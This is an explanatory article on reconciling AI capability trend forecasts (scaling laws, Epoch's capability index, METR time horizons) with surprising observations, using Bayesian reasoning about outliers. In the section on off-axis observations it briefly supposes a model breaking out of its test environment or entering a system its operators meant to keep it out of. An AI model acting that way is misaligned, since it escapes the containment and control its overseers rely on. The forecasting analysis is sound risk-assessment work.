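# When a surprising observation should override a trend forecast in AI risk assessment

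## How can a trend and a direct observation disagree?

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by fitting a line or curve to past data and extending it. People who assess the risks of advanced AI rely on it heavily because most of their questions are about systems that nobody has built yet. They ask how capable next year's models will be, when one could take over much of AI research, and how long a clean safety record will last. Companies have also said they will take further safety measures at certain levels of capability or acceleration, called capability thresholds, and a trend line gives them a rough date to prepare for. Occasionally, a single observation falls far from the line. It then conflicts with years of data, and the forecaster usually can't yet explain why.

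### Eight models on a line and a ninth above it

In an invented example, a company releases a model every three months, and an outside group gives each one the same test. The first eight models score 106, 109, 114, 121, 126, 129, 134 and 141. The best-fitting straight line rises five points per release, and each score is one point above or below it. This difference between an observation and the trend's prediction is called the residual.

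The line predicts 145 for the ninth release. This forecast is uncertain because past models scattered around the line and eight points do not determine its position exactly. The standard regression formula combines both sources of uncertainty into a prediction interval, the range that will contain the next observation with a stated probability if the trend model holds. Here the 95% interval runs from about 141 to 149.

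The ninth model scores 157, which leaves a residual of 12. No earlier residual exceeded 1. The score is an anomaly, which means an observation that the trend model gave a very low probability, whatever caused it.

The surprising result could come from how the model was tested. Perhaps the questions had leaked into its training data, or the company tried forty versions and submitted the one that happened to score highest. An anomaly is called an artefact when it comes from how a result was measured or selected rather than from the thing being measured.

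The score could also be a one-off, meaning that it is genuine but later observations return to the old trend, for instance because the company spent a training budget it cannot repeat. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd raised this possibility about a strong result on agentic tasks (tasks in which a model acts over many steps), calling it "just a single data point" that an unsustainable increase in training compute might explain.

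The remaining possibility is a regime change, a lasting change in the process behind the data. It can appear as a jump to a new level, a new slope, or both. Forecasters can describe a new slope with the slope ratio, which is the recent rate of improvement divided by the earlier rate. If the company's models used to gain 5 points per release and now gain 17, the slope ratio is 3.4.

| Explanation of the ninth score | Ninth model on a clean retest | Tenth model |
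|---|---|---|
| Artefact | about 145 | about 150 |
| One-off | about 157 | about 150 |
| Regime change, new level only | about 157 | about 162 |
| Regime change, new slope only | about 157 | about 174 |

The explanation in every row is compatible with a ninth score of 157, so we can't tell from that score alone which one is right. A retest can reveal an artefact, but distinguishing a one-off from a regime change requires results from later models, which don't exist yet. Until then, the forecaster can only use probability theory to weigh how plausible each explanation was before the score was observed.

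### The trends that forecasters extend

Real trends are messier than this one, partly because the quantity on the vertical axis is often itself the output of a statistical model.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and its compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, credit Kaplan and colleagues with documenting these regularities in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues with refining them in 2022. A common form is

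loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Loss is the model's error in predicting the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. E is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants A and a govern how fast error falls as models grow, and B and b do the same for data. Researchers find all five constants by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to the results. If a were 0.3, making a model ten times larger would halve the term A/N^a and leave the other two terms unchanged. The formula accounts for compute through N and D, because the amount of calculation needed for training grows roughly with their product. The formula gives only the loss, and Sarma and colleagues point out that it is unclear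 how loss relates to general intelligence.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Companies have run more chips in parallel, trained for longer and bought better processors. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for the yearly rate, which compounds to a range of 16-fold to 36-fold over two years. This interval covers only the uncertainty in the average growth rate. A prediction interval for the next training run would be wider, because individual runs scatter around the trend line.

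Capability is harder to put on an axis. Models soon reach the top of any one benchmark (a standardised test for AI models), and an old model and a new one often have no benchmark in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single capability score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks to get round this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the approach, which resembles item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has an unknown capability, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty and slope:

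expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how sharply scores climb around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index, where a model at 150 should score 59% on the one with the shallower slope and 72% on the one with the steeper slope. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the whole table of results, which in the 2025 paper held 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that took different tests can be placed on the same scale if their tests overlap. For example, if one model has scores on tests 1 and 2, and another has scores on tests 2 and 3, test 2 links both models and all three tests.

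The fit depends only on the differences between capability and difficulty, so Epoch AI anchors the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because Epoch fits all the data jointly, new results can slightly shift the score of a model whose own data have not changed, including the scores that define the old trend. Anthropic has an internal version of the index, the AECI.

ECI scores are calculated without release dates, so a trend appears only when someone plots the scores against time. That plot shows a credible candidate for a regime change. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering; non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds both features of a regime change in reasoning models, a one-off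 jump in performance and a trend roughly two to three times as steep. METR's time horizon also shows an acceleration in 2024, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that this is confirmation, because the two measures might share an artefact. A change in a trend can last for years and still be caused by the way it is measured.

The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, builds it in steps that it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Each AI model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve relating the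 model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks lengthen. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). A two-hour horizon means that the model has a 50% chance of succeeding on tasks that take a human about two hours, not that it works alone for two hours. That 50% is an average across tasks. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

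From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Apart from how well such trends have predicted later results, the estimates they are fitted to can be revised. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) described how correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less.

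An error of that sort can create a false anomaly or hide a real one if it is concentrated in the newest models. If it shifts every model's horizon by the same factor, it moves the whole trend line and does neither. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found something close to this second case when it reanalysed the data, treating the human task times as uncertain. A systematic error in those times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

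A residual of a given size can also represent different amounts of progress, depending on where it falls on the trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task is for AI models and compared that with how long it takes people. For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the models barely increases with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart.

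### Observations on the trend's axis and off it

People compare these trend lines with roughly three kinds of direct observation. A benchmark jump is a score far above what anyone expected from earlier models. A demonstration is a model doing something for the first time. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if a model completes a multiweek software project on its own, planners should revise any assumption of slow progress. An incident is an unplanned event in testing or use, such as a model getting into a computer system that its operators meant to keep it out of.

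How an observation conflicts with a forecast depends mostly on whether it measures the same quantity as the trend. If it does, anyone can calculate its residual, which is the observed value minus the value the trend predicted.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, reported such a disagreement in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after the previous leader. Doubling every seven months, five hours would have grown to about 6.4 in that time, so the estimate was nearly twice the trend value. But the suite had few tasks long enough to test such a model, so the estimate's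 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the trend value. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally but still concluded that the January forecast had been much too conservative.

An off-axis observation concerns something the trend doesn't measure, so it has no residual. Suppose a model's ECI falls exactly on the trend line, and the same model then breaks out of its test environment. The trend still holds, but the forecaster may have been wrong to assume that models at this level of the index could not or would not do such a thing. Nearly every risk forecast needs an assumption like this to connect the measured quantity to the feared outcome, and the data that support the trend may provide very little evidence about that assumption.

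Researchers can sometimes measure how closely a capability score tracks another measure of what models can do. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and when the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon. This relationship is also a fitted trend, and individual models deviate from it. Most such relationships are weaker. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI while being very capable in its field, so a modest score is poor evidence that a model is harmless in that field.

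Evidence about something a trend doesn't measure can also make the trend look less alarming. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, went beyond the old task suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Someone who had used the rising time horizon to predict when AI would automate research would have to reconsider, even though every data point still fit the trend.

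The same event can be on-axis for one forecast and off-axis for another. A first serious incident after two quiet years is an on-axis surprise for anyone extrapolating the safety record, but off-axis for anyone extrapolating the ECI. Lewis would go further and argue that AI capability has no good axis, because every available scale measures something related to capability rather than capability itself, and equal steps on a scale may not be equal improvements. If so, even a benchmark jump needs a bridging argument before it counts as evidence about capability.

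Forecasters distinguish the outside view, which predicts a case from the record of similar cases and sets its particulars aside, from the inside view, which reasons from the particulars, especially from what is causing what. On the outside view, the tenth model will probably score about 150, because eight models stayed within a point of the line. On the inside view, it should score 162 or more, because the ninth model used a new training method that the company will surely use again.

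## How well have trend forecasts in AI held up?

Many forecasts based on AI trends can now be checked against results. Forecasts of training loss have been the most accurate. Forecasters have usually been right that models' capabilities would keep improving but wrong about how fast. Scores on individual benchmarks have sometimes risen from near zero to most of the available marks within a year.

### Scaling laws

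Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or compute, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in compute, if allocated optimally, cut the loss by about 11%. The fits also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about five and a half times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

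That advice was wrong. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model that used as much training compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher across a wide range of tests.

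The 2020 curves fitted their own data well, so their residuals did not reveal the mistake. Tomer Porian and colleagues later reproduced both results in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They traced the difference to a warm-up phase that was too long for small models, optimiser settings that did not change with scale, and the way Kaplan's team counted the compute in a model's last layer. Such choices distort small runs more than large ones, which changes the slope of the fitted line.

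Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), could not reproduce one of Hoffmann's three estimates. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. A forecaster who trusted those intervals would have mistaken many ordinary results for anomalies.

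The best-known success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a body of code outside the training data by fitting a curve to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The actual loss was very close to the prediction. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. Those forecasts were mostly accurate, but they left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On another test, scores had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI chose which forecasts to publish, so we can't use the report to estimate how often such predictions fail.

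Researchers still use these laws to plan training runs, but are much less sure that the laws predict abilities. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed earlier data and found that performance on specific tasks scaled predictably only 39% of the time. Sarma and colleagues share this doubt in their 2026 report. The laws also describe only the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from a later stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

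### The time horizon since March 2025

METR's time horizon is a more direct test because it concerns what models can do and METR has kept measuring it. In March 2025, METR published the seven-month doubling time and predicted that within five years AI systems would automate many software tasks that take people a month.

Some forecasters expected a sharp break from the trend in 2025. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by August, because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, and estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

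METR published its latest update in November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal also reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Task suite | Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
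| Original | since 2023 | 165 days |
| Original | since 2024 | 109 days |
| Enlarged, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days |
| Enlarged, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days |
| New, November 2026 | frontier models | about 110 days |

Most of the fall in the doubling time, from seven months to under four, comes from leaving out the older models. The data from 2024 onwards already pointed to a doubling time of three to four months. Epoch AI links that acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. The November figure therefore doesn't indicate a further acceleration in 2026.

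The March 2025 forecast still turned out far too slow. The leading model then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. At the old rate, that horizon would double three times in 21 months, reaching eight hours in November 2026. A working week is about 40 hours, five times as long, and the old trend would not have reached it until early 2028. The change of suite makes this comparison rough, but it is hard to explain a fivefold gap by that alone. Cotra's January 2026 forecast did better because it allowed for a faster recent trend, and the reported result is close to its 80th percentile.

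An error in the slope matters to people planning safety measures mainly because it shifts the dates they plan around. At the old rate, models would reach a month-long horizon (about 167 hours of work) in mid-2029. If the horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, they would reach it in mid-2027.

The speed-up could be an artefact of the tasks. In the enlarged suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the others. ErnestScribbler's robustness check could not test one possible bias: METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes would have the opposite effect to a speed-up, since a steadily improving model should move quickly through that range and then slow down, but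 the horizon doubled faster after the leading models had left it.

### A projected plateau

Exponential trends in technology usually end, and several groups have looked for the end of this one. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading models. A logistic curve starts out almost exponential, straightens, and then levels off. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

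Their logistic curve matched the data much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But the comparison is biased towards the logistic curve because it measures errors in minutes, so the few longest horizons dominate the average. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling equal weight. The logistic curve also has an extra adjustable constant.

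A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of a little under two hours, so the fitted ceiling must be a little under four hours. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. Even the bottom of that model's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a causal model in which a system's horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, each following its own logistic curve. Basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. They proved that a series of such techniques, each growing quickly as the previous one levels off, can look exponential until the last one levels off. If the model is right, growth should have been slowing since the summer unless something new arrived.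 METR reportedly found in its November update that growth was still exponential, although a gentle slowdown would be hard to detect in five months.

They did not present any of this as a rigorous forecast. Their main point was that the data could not exclude a plateau, and the mathematics supports this. If an exponential and a logistic curve start out together, the exponential is only 11% higher when the logistic has reached a tenth of its ceiling, and twice as high at the inflection point. The confidence intervals on recent horizons are at least that wide. METR sees the same weakness in the data but rejects logistic fits, because small changes in the early data produce very different ceilings and because it has seen no slowing. Those are reasons not to forecast a particular ceiling, but they don't show that there isn't one.

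Another objection is that the trend holds only for the kind of task METR uses. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. For September 2026, the projection was 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. OpenAI's central estimate for real work was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and it had grown more slowly since June than the extrapolations implied. Some of this gap may come from Naam's conversion between two scales, and some from internal tasks that nobody could have completed. But METR also found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic checks. The forecast was too low for tasks with checkable answers, but it would have been far too high for ordinary research work.

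### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Loss is an average over all the text a model tries to predict, so it can fall steadily while a particular ability seems to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. GPT-3 models, for example, got almost no short arithmetic problems right until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then accuracy rose steeply.

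Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often creates the sudden jumps in measured ability. Suppose a model gets a mark only if all ten tokens in its answer are right (tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write). If it gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the mark with probability p^10.

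| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady progress in the left column produces a long flat stretch in the right column, followed by a sharp rise. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

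Wei replied that exact answers matter in arithmetic because a nearly right sum is of little use. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues objected in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks, performance stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain level and then rose, even with a smooth scoring rule. Charlie Snell and colleagues showed in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. They used this method to predict abilities in models trained with up to four times as much compute. At today's rate of compute growth, that gives less than a year of warning.

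The metric objection explains many of the jumps, but they can still be harmful. Like the ten-token answer, a cyberattack that needs ten steps fails if any one of them fails. Someone who records only whether attacks succeed will see nothing for years and then a sudden change, while someone who records how often each step succeeds could anticipate it. Lewis would add that neither record is a true scale of capability, and a forecaster has to choose the one closest to the harm in question.

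ARC-AGI-3 is a recent example of such a jump. The benchmark requires models to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so nearly 30 points depended on the setup.

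Epoch AI's formula for benchmark scores gives a rough indication of whether this was a break in the trend or only a steep benchmark. On the steeper of the two benchmarks in its worked example, going from 1% to 70.3% takes about 27 ECI points, or almost two years of progress at the index's recent rate of 14 points a year. On ARC-AGI-3, that rise took eight months. Either ARC-AGI-3 has a much steeper slope than that benchmark, or models improved at this kind of task unusually fast. The March scores couldn't have helped anyone choose between these explanations, because a score near zero gives almost no information about how far a model is from succeeding.

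### How often do technologies jump?

A forecaster who wants a prior probability for sharp breaks can look at trends outside AI. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2020), the research group AI Impacts collected 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the temperatures at which materials superconduct. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. It counted a jump of at least ten years as a discontinuity and one of more than a hundred years as a large discontinuity.

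Ten events produced large discontinuities that the researchers judged robust, meaning they were confident in the data and the earlier trend. These events included the development of nuclear weapons, which greatly increased explosive power, and the Paris Gun of 1918, which greatly increased artillery range. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain discontinuities. About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. Averaged over the years covered, each trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity and about a 1% chance per year of a discontinuity of any size.

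These rates are probably too high for a typical technology, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends hoping to find discontinuities. Sparse records can make a gradual rise between two distant data points look like a leap, but they can also hide small leaps.

A bigger difficulty in applying the rates to AI is that they cover only very large jumps. With a doubling time of seven months, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by more than 100,000. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate, which Cotra found surprising, was only about a year ahead of the old trend. Even AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system often credited with starting the deep-learning boom, was not a ten-year discontinuity when AI Impacts compared it with the two preceding years. The study is good evidence against expecting decades of progress overnight, but it can't supply a base rate for jumps of a year or less, or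 for trends that steepen without jumping, which are the breaks that have mattered in AI so far.

### When causes should limit a trend

Base rates like this one are part of the outside view, and forecasters disagree about how much weight to give it. In *The Outside View isn't magic*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) treats the outside view as ordinary induction. Comparing a building project with similar past projects, for instance, amounts to running a regression on them. He argues that the outside view helps people notice that they have left something out or are too optimistic, but adds nothing once they understand the causes well enough. Without that understanding, arguments tend to become "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on the comparison that suits it.

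Armstrong judges an unexplained trend by whether it probably has an explanation that nobody has found yet. Moore's law, the long exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip, passes this test. It has held for decades and through several changes of technology, so something is presumably sustaining it. Ray Kurzweil's curve of accelerating change, which runs from the origin of life to modern computers, fails because its early part rests on a few hand-picked events that each already have their own explanation. The time horizon trend is much closer to Moore's law, since growing compute is a plausible common cause, although the trend has a far shorter record.

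In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo objected that people had come to use "outside view" to mean extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several models, and distrusting ideas that sound strange. The evidence for the outside view mostly concerned comparing a case with a suitable reference class. Kokotajlo recommended naming the actual method, so that each one is judged on its own record. Studies of late building projects, for example, are not evidence that extending a trend gives accurate forecasts.

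Researchers who study business and economic forecasting give more specific advice. *Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993) advises forecasters to write down which way known causes are pushing a series before extending its trend. If the causes push against the recent trend, the forecaster should predict no further change. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) also advises flattening a trend when the series is unstable, when its short-run and long-run directions differ, or when the forecast covers a longer period than the historical data.

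Extrapolating AI trends over a year or two is reasonable because compute and investment have been pushing in the same direction as the trend. Using seven years of time-horizon data to forecast 2040 is harder to justify. Knowing what drives a trend can also justify a shorter limit on extrapolation. Some forecasters expected the fast pace since 2024 to fade once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending, because spending on it could then grow only as fast as the total budget.

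"Golden Rule of Forecasting: Be Conservative" calls a flatter forecast conservative because it stays close to what people already know. In risk assessment, it is usually more cautious to overestimate a trend than to underestimate it, and flattening METR's trend in 2025 would have slowed a forecast that was already too slow. Causal arguments have a mixed record here as well. The arguments for a jump from reinforcement learning in 2025 and for a plateau both relied on reasonable mechanisms, and both did worse than a line fitted to the data from 2024 onwards. But forecasters needed a reason to start the line in 2024 rather than 2019, and the best one was causal: companies had begun to train models in a new way.

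### What the public record can support

All these comparisons depend on data that people outside the companies can see. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast capability milestones, but found the evidence too thin and audited it instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Costa selected them for their importance and available data.

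Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Compute figures are missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed 2026 release in the sample. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, have compute figures, but METR had measured none of them. A forecaster who wants to predict capability from compute therefore has seven data points, and companies' disclosure choices determined which systems those are.

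Costa also checked whether METR's original and enlarged suites give the same trend. If the enlarged suite had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, plotting the new horizons against the old on logarithmic scales would give a slope of 1. For the seven models measured on both suites, the slope was 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. At that slope, a horizon that doubles on the original suite rises 2.3-fold on the enlarged one, so changing the suite alone would shorten a 165-day doubling time to 137 days. METR's recalculation gave 131 days. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in slope would require about 31 models measured on both suites.

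The sources also overlap heavily. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit that were not just release records, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. This share partly reflects how Costa built the sample, and METR's openness about its methods made the check possible. But those 52 measurements share tasks, graders and a fitting method, so an error in any of these could distort the whole trend while leaving every residual small.

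## What does probability theory say about an observation far from the trend?

When a score falls far from a trend line, a forecaster has to decide how much to trust each. Probability theory gives a definite answer once the forecaster states some assumptions. Statisticians have spent decades working out which assumptions give sensible answers for outliers (observations far from the rest of the data).

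### Bayes's rule in odds form

Bayes's rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. For two competing explanations, its simplest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the ratio of the two explanations' probabilities before the observation, and the posterior odds are that ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the observation is under one explanation as under the other.

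Suppose a forecaster thinks a surprising score is three times as likely to be an artefact as a regime change. A second group then retests the model on fresh questions and gets the same high score. If a regime change would pass this check 90% of the time and an artefact 10%, the likelihood ratio is 9 in favour of a regime change. The odds go from 3 to 1 against a regime change to 3 to 1 in favour.

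The physicist E. T. Jaynes preferred to work with the logarithm of the odds, as in *Testing binary hypotheses with binary data*, part of his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003). Multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio then becomes addition. Jaynes used decibels, and adding 10 decibels multiplies the odds by ten.

Because the rule compares explanations, a reading that is very improbable under the trend casts doubt on the trend only if some other explanation makes the reading more probable than the trend does.

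### Normal errors produce a compromise

Often the forecaster wants a revised number rather than a choice between explanations. The standard approach assumes that beliefs about the true value follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation τ. It also assumes that the reading x differs from the true value by a normal error with standard deviation σ. The new estimate is then

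m + w × (x − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The term x − m is the residual. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the two spreads, so the estimate moves by the same fraction of the residual even when the residual is very large.

For the invented company with nine models, the first eight scores predicted 145 for the ninth model, which scored 157. The line's height at the ninth release, estimated from those eight scores, has a standard deviation of about 0.9, and individual models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 1.15. So w is about 0.38, and the estimated height rises by 0.38 × 12, to 149.5. If someone had mistyped the score as 1,157, the same formula would have raised the estimate to 527.

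The new estimate, 149.5, fits neither source of information. It is five standard deviations above the height that the first eight scores implied and more than six below the ninth score, yet the formula gives it a standard deviation of only 0.7. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012), a review of fifty years of research on such conflicts, calls this kind of compromise unrealistic when it contradicts the sources it came from.

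Most trend-fitting software would give the same 149.5, because least squares, the usual way to fit a line, amounts to assuming normal errors. Refitting the line to all nine scores also raises the estimated scatter from about 1.2 to 3.7. The 95% prediction interval for the tenth model then runs from about 144 to 166. We would expect a tenth score of 150 if the ninth was an artefact or a one-off, and 162 if there was a lasting jump to a new level. Both values fall inside the interval, so neither would look unusual.

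### Heavy tails let one side win

The compromise comes from how fast the normal curve falls. Its logarithm drops with the square of the distance from the centre, so one miss of 12 points counts against an explanation as much as four misses of 6 points. Dividing the miss between the line and the reading is therefore always better than assigning all of it to one of them.

A heavy-tailed distribution gives extreme values far more weight than a normal distribution does. For example, the density of the Cauchy distribution at distance d from its centre is 1/(π(1 + d²)), which at four units is about 140 times the standard normal density. With heavy tails, one large error is more likely than two medium ones, so the best estimate stays close to either the trend forecast or the observation.

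In "The Bayesian Approach to the Rejection of Outliers" (1961), Bruno de Finetti objected to discarding observations by a separate rule. He argued that an outlier should get little weight only if that follows from what the forecaster already believes about errors.

The blog post *Bayesian surprise* (2017) compares two extreme cases, a normal prior with Cauchy errors and a Cauchy prior with normal errors. The table adds a third case, in which both are normal. In all three, the trend predicts 0 and every distribution has a scale of 1. The entries are the revised estimates.

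| Reading | Both normal | Normal prior, Cauchy errors | Cauchy prior, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.02 | 99.98 |

With Cauchy errors, a reading of 2 moves the estimate further than a reading of 100 does. Under this assumption, very large errors are believable but very large departures from the trend are not, so the forecaster concludes that the reading of 100 was wrong. With a Cauchy prior, the forecaster finds a large departure more believable than a large error, and abandons the old belief almost entirely.

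Philip Dawid's "Posterior Expectations for Large Observations" (1973) gave conditions under which an increasingly extreme reading eventually has no effect on the estimate. Anthony O'Hagan's 1979 work on outlier rejection extended the analysis to samples of several observations. It showed that outliers are never rejected when errors are normal, but can be when errors follow Student's t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with adjustable tails. "Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models" (2025) establishes a similar result for linear regression, the method behind most trend lines.

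In "Outliers and Credence for Location Parameter Inference" (1990), O'Hagan later described how heavy a tail is with a number called its credence. If a density falls off as 1/d^c at large distances, its credence is c, so the Cauchy distribution has a credence of 2. When several readings of the same quantity form two conflicting groups, the credences within each group add up, and the group with the larger total determines the estimate. If one Cauchy reading conflicts with eight that agree with one another, the totals are 2 and 16, so the estimate follows the eight. But each later Cauchy reading that agrees with the outlier adds 2 to the smaller total.

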